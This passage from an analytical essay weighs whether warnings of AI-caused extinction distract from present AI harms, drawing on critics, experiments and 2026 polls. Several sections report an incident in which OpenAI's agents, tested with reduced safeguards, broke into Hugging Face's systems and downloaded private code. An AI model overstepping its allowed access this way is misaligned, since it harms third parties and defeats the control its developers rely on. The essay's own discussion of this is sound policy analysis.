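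*AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023), from the think tank Data & Society, accepts that some of the letter's signatories meant well but argues that they left the industry to set its own standards. Data & Society wanted the government to enforce the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five non-binding principles that the White House had published in 2022. The criticism is only partly fair, because the letter also called for a regulator and for a government moratorium if the companies did not stop by themselves.

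Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, made the argument to a wider audience in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They describe landlords, courts and hospitals that use software to discriminate, and management programs that deprive workers of wages they are owed. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that people who promise an AI paradise and people who fear an AI apocalypse contribute to the same hype. They advise readers to ask what task a product automates and who benefits, and to refuse the product if the answers are unsatisfactory.

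The critics also dispute who counts as an expert. In 2023 Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute in New York, told the journal Nature that letters from industry leaders were limiting who could take part in the discussion. Bender made a similar complaint about the coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Prospect, which quotes her, describes interviewers who trust insiders uncritically and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". The complaint is strong for policing, welfare or work, because the people affected and the social scientists who study them know things that engineers do not. It is weaker for the question of whether developers can control a more capable model, since that depends heavily on how the models work.

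### Four versions of the distraction argument

Critics often call extinction warnings a distraction. They can mean at least four things by this, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

| Version | Premises | Conclusion | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Attention | People can follow only a few worries about AI at a time. Extinction is more gripping than bias or wage theft. | The warnings make the public care less about present harms. | Surveys and experiments on what people worry about |
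| 2. Resources | Money, researchers and legislators' time are limited. The warnings draw them towards future systems. | Less research and lawmaking deals with present harms. | Records of grants, jobs and laws |
| 3. Blame | People and organisations are responsible for present harms. The warnings portray machines as the ones who act. | Those people and organisations escape responsibility. | Court cases, laws and companies' explanations of incidents |
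| 4. Advertising | Only an immensely powerful product could end humanity. Investors, customers and governments want powerful products. | The warnings bring AI companies money and influence, even when the speakers are sincere. | What companies gain after issuing warnings |

BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) makes the plainest case that fear of extinction draws attention away from present harms. It argues that talk of catastrophe "sells too well", so that invented facts, privacy breaches and lost creative work look trivial beside the end of humanity. University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports the same complaint from academic ethicists, who also blame journalists for inviting the predictions. The argument's doubtful premise is that attention is limited. Worrying about extinction might make a person more interested in everything AI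 does, and researchers have tested this.

The resources version of the argument could be true even if the public cared about both kinds of harm. Hanna and Bender argue that companies misdirect regulators by publishing poor research about imaginary scenarios. In *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a Truthdig interview with Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, Gebru recalls that people who feared superintelligence were once on the fringe of her field and easy to avoid. Then effective altruists began putting hundreds of millions of dollars into companies such as Anthropic, and she came to feel that they were "actually preventing me from doing my job".

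Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* applies the advertising argument to governments as well as investors. A country that believes AI is an all-powerful machine will want to have it before its rivals do. The editorial concludes that the warnings encourage investment and weaken the case for regulating the industry. Luccioni and LaCroix fear nearly the opposite effect on regulation, arguing that the warnings support licensing rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Both arguments could be right only if the warnings weaken some rules and strengthen others.

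Luccioni and LaCroix combine all four versions by calling the alarm about AI a moral panic. They take the term from the sociologist Stanley Cohen, who described in 1972 how the press exaggerates a minor incident, public figures condemn some group as a threat to society, experts propose remedies, and the resulting controls outlast the fear. The condemned group is usually weak. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the alarm about AI comes from the heads of the companies that sell it, and that its target is an imagined machine. They are almost as critical of protesters who denounce "AI" in general, because in their view this makes many separate products look like a single powerful agent.

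A moral panic is, by definition, a fear out of proportion to the danger. The theory can therefore explain how an exaggerated fear of AI would spread, but somebody still has to show that this fear is exaggerated. It also explains company leaders better than it explains PauseAI's volunteers or Bernie Sanders, who have no AI product to sell.

### Do the warnings let companies escape blame?

Luccioni and LaCroix's main example of misplaced blame is the break-in at Hugging Face. They argue that talk of "rogue" and "autonomous" agents turned OpenAI's failure to secure its test into a story about unpredictable software. The facts partly support them, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards itself, which raises ordinary questions about negligence. But they understate what happened when they write that the agents accessed the internet to examine datasets. The agents broke into another company's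 systems and downloaded private code. A full account needs both the company's decisions and the agents' unexpected behaviour, because a court would ask whether OpenAI should have foreseen what the agents did.

A clearer case of a company blaming its software involved an Air Canada chatbot that gave a grieving customer wrong information about a discount. When he asked for the money, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. The critics are right that organisations will try to blame the machine, but Air Canada did so without any talk of superintelligence or extinction.

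Luccioni and LaCroix also cite a German ruling that made chatbot operators liable for their products' false statements, and Anthropic's 2025 copyright settlement, the largest on record. They see these as isolated successes in holding AI companies to account in a few countries, and as proof that existing negligence, copyright and consumer protection laws would cover much of what AI companies do if officials enforced them.

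The usual reply to the blame version is that firms can be responsible for both present and future harms. Someone who thinks a machine may kill everyone has a strong reason to hold its maker responsible, and many of the warnings do blame people. Coxon accused two companies by name of gambling with lives. The pause letter called for liability for harm that AI causes. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would send offenders to prison and let courts dissolve their companies, penalties far heavier than anything DAIR proposed.

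So extinction warnings do not generally shift blame to machines. It is more plausible that phrases such as "rogue agent" make it easier for a company to present its own carelessness as a surprise. The critics support even this narrower claim with examples rather than measurements, and they have not shown that regulators or juries treat companies more leniently after hearing extinction warnings.

The two kinds of harm can also share remedies. In August 2023, Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. A rule requiring developers to test their models before release, admit outside auditors and pay for the damage their models cause would apply to both a biased hiring tool and an agent that breaks into computers. But the overlap is limited. Checking a benefits system for racial bias takes different skills from checking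 whether a model hides its intentions, and someone has to decide how many auditors of each kind to hire.

### How unlikely must a catastrophe be before people can ignore it?

Nature's editorial called existential risk a "fearmongering" narrative and contrasted it with serious discussion of actual risks. The philosopher Huw Price, who helped found a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, replied with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it (Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*).

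His main illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied its rocket seals warned that the cold could make them fail. NASA officials said they were appalled by the warning, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman questioned afterwards put the real figure near one in 100.

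Price suggests a stricter standard for a danger to the whole species. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and he treats that rate as a very rough upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI. The typical machine learning researcher in AI Impacts' 2022 survey put the risk at 5%, which is half a million times higher. Price accepts that such estimates are imprecise and disputed, with leading researchers on both sides. But he argues that dismissing the danger takes stronger evidence than taking it seriously, because anyone who dismisses it has to be almost certain it is not real. He doubts that Nature's editors had the expertise to be that certain.

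The principle can apply too widely. A one in 100 risk to seven astronauts amounts to 0.07 expected deaths. A risk of about one in 100 billion to all eight billion people amounts to the same expected loss, and almost any invention could carry a risk that small. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a big enough threatened loss seems to justify any demand, however unlikely the threat. Price answers that the problem does not arise here because AI researchers give probabilities that are far from tiny.

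Price has a good case against the advice to stop talking about extinction. He offers less on the critics' main question of how to divide money and attention between a disputed catastrophe and harms that are certain. He recommends a research community that works on both. His principle that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves attention could also support one of Nature's own warnings, that talk of all-powerful AI may drive countries into an arms race, because such a race could help to cause a terrible war.

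### TESCREAL

Gebru and Torres go beyond the claim that the warnings distract people. They argue that the same group of ideologies produced both the fear of superintelligence and the drive to build it. In 2023 they began calling this group TESCREAL, after the initials of the seven ideologies in it.

| Ideology | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to radically improve their bodies and minds |
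| Extropianism | An organised form of transhumanism from the 1990s that hoped for much longer lives and expansion into space |
| Singularitarianism | AI will improve itself until it far surpasses human intelligence |
| Cosmism (its modern form) | Intelligence should spread through space and eventually redesign the universe |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better; the name of the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings |
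| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-run future is a key moral priority |

Torres, once a longtermist, says in the interview that the acronym began as shorthand. The two were writing a paper about the people behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that matches people across most mental tasks. They kept having to list each person's affiliations. Nick Bostrom alone was a transhumanist, took part in the extropian movement, helped found longtermism and had close ties to the rationalists and effective altruists.

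The paper traces the seven ideologies back to eugenics. From the late nineteenth century, eugenicists tried to change the population by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. Later in the century, genetic engineering raised the possibility of changing people within one generation, and Gebru and Torres treat modern transhumanism as a second wave of the same project. They argue that the old prejudices survived too, and point to leading figures who are preoccupied with IQ or cite Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and intelligence. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that the movement to build AGI harms marginalised groups and uses the language of safety to evade accountability.

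On this theory, accelerationists and people who fear extinction are more alike than they seem. Both expect AI to produce either a paradise or an apocalypse, though they disagree about which is more likely. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) notes that Marc Andreessen described himself as a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while. In Truthdig in October 2025, Torres applied the theory to Yudkowsky and Soares's book and accused the two men of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind concern about safety.

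Gebru and Torres also argue in their paper, without relying on history, that a system meant to do everything cannot be made safe, as Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Engineers test a machine against the job it has to do, so they cannot design adequate tests for a system with no defined job. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build tools with a clear, limited purpose instead. Their proposal is surprisingly close to MIRI's plan, which would halt work on general systems but make exceptions for specialised ones.

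The theory's historical part has drawn more objections. One is that it relies on guilt by association. Huxley's views on breeding have no bearing on whether developers can control a superintelligence, which depends on how AI systems behave. Gebru and Torres could answer that the prejudices persist, and where they quote living people, that is fair criticism of those people. But this answer would not address Geoffrey Hinton's reasons for worrying.

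Another objection is that the acronym lumps together people who disagree. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders may miss, such as that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Republicans and Democrats similarly share a belief in elections. But Brennan argues that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all. Many effective altruists fear AI without wanting to become posthuman, and some spend much of their money on malaria nets. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, has said he has never met a cosmist.

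The test for including an ideology also looks too loose. A blog post, *Against TESCREALISM*, points out that Democratic politics is also influential among people who work on AI, and asks whether it should join the list. Gebru and Torres have a partial defence. According to a summary by Globaia, a group that makes educational graphics, they do not claim that everyone linked to these ideologies holds every view described, and they accept that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to the ideologies. Their claim is about what drives the race, which is easier to defend but makes the theory a poor guide to what any particular person believes.

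TESCREAL explains the origin of the extinction warnings better than it explains who repeats them now. Steve Bannon and the evangelical leaders who signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, for instance, are not transhumanists. Torres's demands also overlap with those of some people who warn of extinction. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which Stop AI would welcome.

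Effective altruism has also gained opponents who do not want AI regulated at all. In September 2026, an X account linked to the US Department of War announced that the country "will NEVER be an effective altruist country", according to *P(doom)*, a student newspaper column (Mathur, 2026).

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are milder sceptics. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as "normal". They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

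They separate several stages that forecasts often merge. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organisations then rearrange their work around them. The last stages are slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. Hospitals, banks and courts have more reasons to move slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm and the law requires care. On this view, society would have time to notice problems and correct them.

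They also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power, arguing that even a very capable system can do little harm if people limit what it can access, monitor it and can shut it off. They therefore prefer policies that help society withstand failures, such as better computer security and incident reporting, to restrictions on who may build advanced models. They fear that such restrictions would concentrate the technology in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if one of them failed.

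The break-in at Hugging Face supports their advice about access and monitoring, because OpenAI could have prevented it with tighter limits on its agents. It fits less well with their confidence in slow adoption. The agents did the damage during a test inside the company, before any hospital or bank had to decide whether to use them. AI that automates AI research would also start work inside the laboratory, where few of the usual delays apply. Slow adoption still protects jobs and institutions for a time, but it offers less protection against an accident at the developer.

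Narayanan had made a simpler objection two years earlier, with the philosopher Seth Lazar and the programmer Jeremy Howard, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that if the industry leaders who signed that May's statement believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, those leaders ought to close their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the leaders did not believe this, other dangers were more urgent, including nuclear war and climate change.

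### What the AI of late 2026 changes

In 2023 the *Stochastic Parrots* team called powerful digital minds "imaginary", which carried little risk of embarrassment at the time. Hanna and Bender went further in 2024, comparing language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give stock answers at random, and denying that the models could reason. They also complained that nobody could check OpenAI's claim that its models solved problems absent from their training data.

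The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 settles that last point, since no training data contained a proof that mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years. A system that helps to prove such a theorem is solving new problems, though people can still argue about whether it understands what it writes.

This does not show that superintelligence is near. Luccioni and LaCroix now write more cautiously that it does not exist and "may never come to fruition". That is true, but governments prepare for many events that may never happen. Some of Luccioni and LaCroix's other evidence is out of date. They cite an experiment in which programmers who used AI tools took 19% longer to finish their tasks, but those tools dated from early 2025, and AI companies have since released far more capable ones.

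The rest of the critics' case mostly holds whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence. Robert Williams's night in a cell, the Kenyan workers' pay, the use of artists' work without permission and the question of who gets to decide about AI do not depend on that. The argument about systems with no defined purpose becomes stronger as the systems become more capable, because an untested ability can then do more damage. The complaint about concentrated power also becomes stronger, because control of a more capable system is worth more.

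Better AI also changes the critics' argument about work. Hanna and Bender described employers who replaced workers with shoddy software, then hired them back at lower pay to correct its mistakes. If the software makes fewer mistakes, employers may not hire those workers back.

The distraction argument is harder to make if the danger from superintelligence might be real. Critics then have to weigh that danger against present harms and show that present harms receive too small a share of money and attention. If superintelligence is a fantasy, they only have to show that some money or attention goes to it, because all of it is wasted. The version of the argument that treats warnings as advertising also weakens, because a company that may profit from calling its product dangerously powerful may also be describing it correctly.

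The dilemma that Narayanan and his co-writers posed in 2023 is now more awkward for the companies than for their critics. It was reasonable then to assume that most signatories thought the danger was distant. But Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, now sees a serious risk of extinction within a decade, and the company is still building more capable models.

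## Does fear of extinction crowd out concern about present harms?

The public attention version of the distraction argument is the easiest of the four to test, because it predicts that people who hear more about extinction will worry less about jobs, bias and surveillance. For that to happen, the warnings have to reach people and alarm them, and the new worry has to replace an older one instead of adding to it.

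### What the argument needs

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the wider argument from editorials, interviews and blog posts. Critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. They also assume that these effects would take effort away from present harms.

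For each supposed effect of extinction talk, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would make people neglect present harms. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom than the warnings, since it could have both excited investors and alarmed researchers. The extra money could also pay for work on bias.

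They treat the influence of executives similarly. Tobacco and energy companies were prominent in debates about their own products, where they usually downplayed the dangers, so AI companies would probably have had influence without any talk of extinction. AI companies also don't always steer the discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, the company took the feature offline and its chief executive called the results unacceptable.

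Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, which is weaker than concluding that it is false. Some of their evidence is weak. They cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown while extinction attracted more attention. Those searches might have grown faster without the attention to extinction. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer.

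They do accept that some distraction is possible. A developer that fears biased or abusive output might spend time cleaning its model's training data, while one that fears extinction might think that work useless. Experiments can test whether ordinary people's worries compete in the same way.

### Three experiments with news headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three such experiments online in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes them. The researchers preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Study 3, in June, had 4,800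 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

Participants in three groups saw five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate risks such as bias, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

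Everyone then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, participants rated "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that people's answers mixed up how probable a problem was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood over the next ten years and impact if the problem occurred. In Study 3, participants rated capability, likelihood and impact.

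If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should rate immediate risks lower than the control group does. The table gives the differences that Hoes and Gilardi estimated, in points on the rating scale. A P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted these values because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four of 69 tests would look significant even if no headline had changed anybody's mind.

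| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
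| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, so the experiments were a fair test of the distraction argument. The argument predicts that concern about immediate risks will fall, but six of the seven estimated effects on that concern are positive. Only the Study 1 estimate remains statistically significant after the adjustment, so the table is better evidence that concern did not fall than that it rose.

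Participants in Study 3 also thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had just read. They rated the two about equally for impact, which is odd if they took the question literally, since existential risks could end humanity. This suggests that the impact ratings are a rough measure at best.

Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, praised the paper when it appeared. He said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

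### The result that leans towards distraction

In Study 2, people who had read headlines about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The adjusted P value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold, but the result is practically as strong as one at 0.049. The drop also fits the complaint in the *BMJ* that ordinary harms look trivial beside the end of humanity. The same headlines seemed to raise ratings of how likely immediate risks were by 0.36 points, though that estimate is much less certain.

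Study 3 asked the impact question again on the same scale. This time the estimate was +0.11, with an unadjusted P value of 0.45. The range of effects that fits this result can be worked out from those two numbers; the calculation is an addition here and does not come from the paper. A P value of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.755 standard errors from zero. The standard error is therefore

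0.11 ÷ 0.755 ≈ 0.146,

and the 95% interval is

0.11 ± (1.96 × 0.146), or about −0.18 to +0.40.

A fall of 0.18 points is 2% of the scale's range. Study 3 therefore rules out all but a small distraction effect of this kind, at the usual level of confidence.

Chance still does not easily explain the difference between the two studies' results. The unadjusted P value in Study 2 rounds to 0.00, so the standard error of its estimate was at most 0.15. The two estimates differ by 0.53 points, which is at least 2.5 times the standard error of that difference, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a hundred comparisons. The comparison is a little unfair, because the −0.42 estimate stands out among many results, and the most extreme of many results usually shrinks when someone repeats the test.

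The studies also differed in design. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant in that study rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated every statement. Either difference could have affected the results. A simple average of the two estimates is a fall of roughly 0.15 points, so a reader who trusts both studies equally should allow for a slight distraction effect on this one rating.

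### From five headlines to months of news

Participants saw the headlines once and answered immediately. Months of alarming news could have a stronger effect, or people could get used to it. The participants had volunteered through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender, but people who take paid online surveys may know more about AI than the average voter.

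The ratings have a more basic weakness as a test, because participants don't have to choose between risks and can give every one a nine. The distraction argument is about what happens when people do have to choose, such as when deciding which petition to sign or which candidate to support. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks and to sign a petition, but their published case against distraction depends on the separate ratings.

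Extinction could also crowd out other subjects when editors choose what to publish, because an editor who runs one AI story a day has to leave the others out. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines which found that alarming coverage of AI often included existential themes, but this finding doesn't establish that those stories displaced others. To test that, a researcher would have to count stories on each subject over time and check whether those about bias and jobs became rarer when extinction was in the news.

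Study 3 partly repeated the first two, which makes the findings more reliable, but the same two people ran all three in 2024. That was before the Hugging Face break-in and the insiders' warnings of 2026. Warnings might affect people differently if they find them more believable.

### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace, Americans heard far more about extinction than any experiment could have exposed them to. By 20 September, 69% of Americans had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

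The share of people who feared extinction depended on the question asked. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports on a Politico poll from two weeks earlier that asked how large the risk was, in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%.

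A stricter question produced a much lower figure in October. In an ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll, 33% said there was a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The poll asked about other dangers in the same terms. After a month of warnings about the end of humanity, more people still saw a high risk of each of these than of extinction: AI hacking secure computers (73%), the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62%), and greater economic inequality (54%).

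Quinnipiac also asked people to choose which worried them more, and 52% picked humans using AI to harm humanity while 33% picked autonomous AI agents. The larger group includes people thinking of present harms, but also some who fear that a terrorist will use AI to make a biological weapon.

Pollsters have to ask the same question twice to find out whether concern about present harms fell as fear of extinction spread. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) gives Quinnipiac's earlier figures, and *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (WSHU, 2026) gives its later figure on data centres. *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) gives the comparison for the summer.

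| View | Pollster | Earlier | Later | Includes the September surge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac | 55% in March 2026 | 53% in late September | Yes |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | Reuters/Ipsos | 36% in August 2026 | 39% by 20 September | Yes |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac | 56% in 2025 | 70% in March 2026 | No |
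| Against a data centre in the local area | Annenberg | 49% in February and March 2026 | 61% in June and July | No |
| Against a data centre in the local area | Quinnipiac | 65% of adults in March 2026 | Nearly three-quarters of voters in late September | Yes, but among different groups |

General concern about AI barely moved in September. Reuters/Ipsos interviewed 1,277 people, and its three-point rise is within sampling error if its August sample was about as large. Quinnipiac's two-point fall is also within sampling error. Neither poll shows the drop we would expect if the distraction argument were right, although neither could detect a very small one.

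Worry about jobs grew before the surge and remained high after it. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. The increase was largest among adults under 30, from 62% to 75%. In David Shor's September polling, which thezvi reported, 80% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job loss within five to ten years. The questions differ too much to reveal a change of a few points, but a collapse in concern about jobs would have been obvious.

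Opposition to data centres probably grew during the autumn. Quinnipiac's earlier figure is for all adults and its later one is for voters, so part of the increase may come from the change of group. Other polls also suggest an increase. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey in which 65% of adults opposed a data centre in their community. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 76% of voters did in an NBC exit poll in November.

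The evidence on concern for children predates the surge. In Annenberg's summer survey, the share of people who expected AI to harm children's safety online was 50 percentage points larger than the share who expected it to help. Of the 13 subjects in the survey, only privacy had a worse balance. The survey ended in July, so it cannot show whether parents have become more or less worried since then.

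### Other explanations for the trends

These polls cannot show whether extinction talk leaves other concerns alone or even strengthens them. Nearly everyone heard the warnings in September 2026, so there was no similar group of people who had not. The experiments could test the effect because their control group saw no headlines. Concern about jobs might have risen faster without the warnings. It was also already so common that it had little room to grow.

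At the same time, employers were blaming AI for job cuts, electricity bills were rising near some data centres, and candidates were campaigning on both subjects. The Hugging Face break-in gave people reason to worry about computer security as well as about losing control of AI. A poll cannot separate the effect of Coxon's posts from the effects of these other events.

The timing also suggests that data centres became unpopular for reasons specific to them. Opposition to them in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys rose by 12 points between early spring and July, while views of AI's effect on the country did not change. In the August survey in Talking Points Memo, where people explained their opposition in their own words, 28% of answers mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry, so fear of extinction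 could account for at most a small part of that opposition.

Fear of extinction has grown on the American left without a fall in concern about present harms, which suggests that one does not drive out the other. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, at 45% and then 44%. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that the share of Democrats who were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from about half in 2025 to about two-thirds in September 2026.

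The October poll in The Pulse of NH has the same pattern. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction (40% to 24%) and a high risk of greater inequality (66% to 36%). The party more worried about extinction was also more worried about inequality, which is some evidence against the idea that one fear crowds out the other. But party loyalty could explain both fears. President Trump dismisses the warnings and supports data centres, so his opponents have a reason to oppose him on both.

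The experiments can show cause and effect, but they tested only a brief exposure. The polls cover months of real news but can't establish what caused any change in concern. Neither found a large fall in concern about present harms. Together they are strong evidence against the claim that frightening people about extinction stops them worrying about anything else AI does. There could still be a small effect, or one that works through editors and legislators.

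### Agreeing with a pollster and changing a vote

People can agree with a worrying statement about AI without caring much about it. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026)). Nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails. People could answer either question this way without giving up anything else they wanted from a government.

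Concern about AI looks much weaker when polls compare it with other issues. In *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, Boudreau (2026) reports that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September, more than twice the share in December but far below the shares who named the cost of living or jobs. Shor found that AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week of September as in the previous year, but most other issues still mattered more to them.

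That sudden jump counts against the premise that attention to AI is limited. If total attention can grow so quickly, extinction could take a larger share without reducing the attention paid to present harms. The extra attention would have to come from other subjects, such as health care or immigration. Shor's ranking of issues does not show which of AI's dangers the newly interested voters had in mind.

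November's exit polls included both kinds of question. In NBC's poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives the same total but describes the question as covering AI as well, so some of these voters may have been thinking of AI in general.

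The 56% figure is less striking than it sounds because voters could name as many major factors as they liked. In CBS's exit poll, roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said so of the cost of living. When CBS asked for the single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News (2026)). A New York Times and Siena poll in early September had likewise found that 61% of likely voters opposed building AI data centres but that few treated them as a priority, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026).

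Local ballots are better evidence of what people will act on. By one count in The Free Press Journal, 41 measures to restrict data centres went before voters in ten states, and the industry won only one. The votes came eight weeks after Coxon's resignation, so the warnings had not made voters indifferent to a harm close to home. The results are weaker evidence of how people rank that harm against extinction, because a town that can refuse a data centre has no practical way to refuse a superintelligence.

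## Are research, money and lawmaking diverted?

Foundations, universities and legislatures decide who studies AI's harms and which of them the law covers. The resources version of the distraction argument is that fear of extinction has drawn these institutions' money, staff and time away from present harms.

### What would count as diversion

Diversion means less work on present harms than there would have been without the extinction warnings. Growth in AI safety does not prove diversion, because the extra money and people may not have come from work on present harms. Diversion can also happen while work on present harms is growing. Suppose a foundation spent $10 million on algorithmic bias last year and planned to spend $15 million this year, but warnings about superintelligence worried its trustees and they approved only $12 million. Spending on bias would still rise by $2 million, but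 it would be $3 million lower than it would have been without the warnings.

Outsiders rarely learn how a foundation would otherwise have spent its money. But they can check whether spending on present harms fell as spending on safety rose, what safety donors funded before, and whether officials dropped one subject when they took up the other.

Grunewald, whose work on Google searches Swoboda and colleagues cite, made an early attempt in 2023 to measure whether existential risk drew attention away from other topics. He found that prominent AI ethics researchers gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring's wave of extinction coverage. He also estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches for 14 other topics. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When interest in existential risk rose, interest in copyright seemed to fall, while interest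 in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, seemed to increase. The estimates are valid only if nothing left out of the model influenced both kinds of search, an assumption Grunewald himself thought false.

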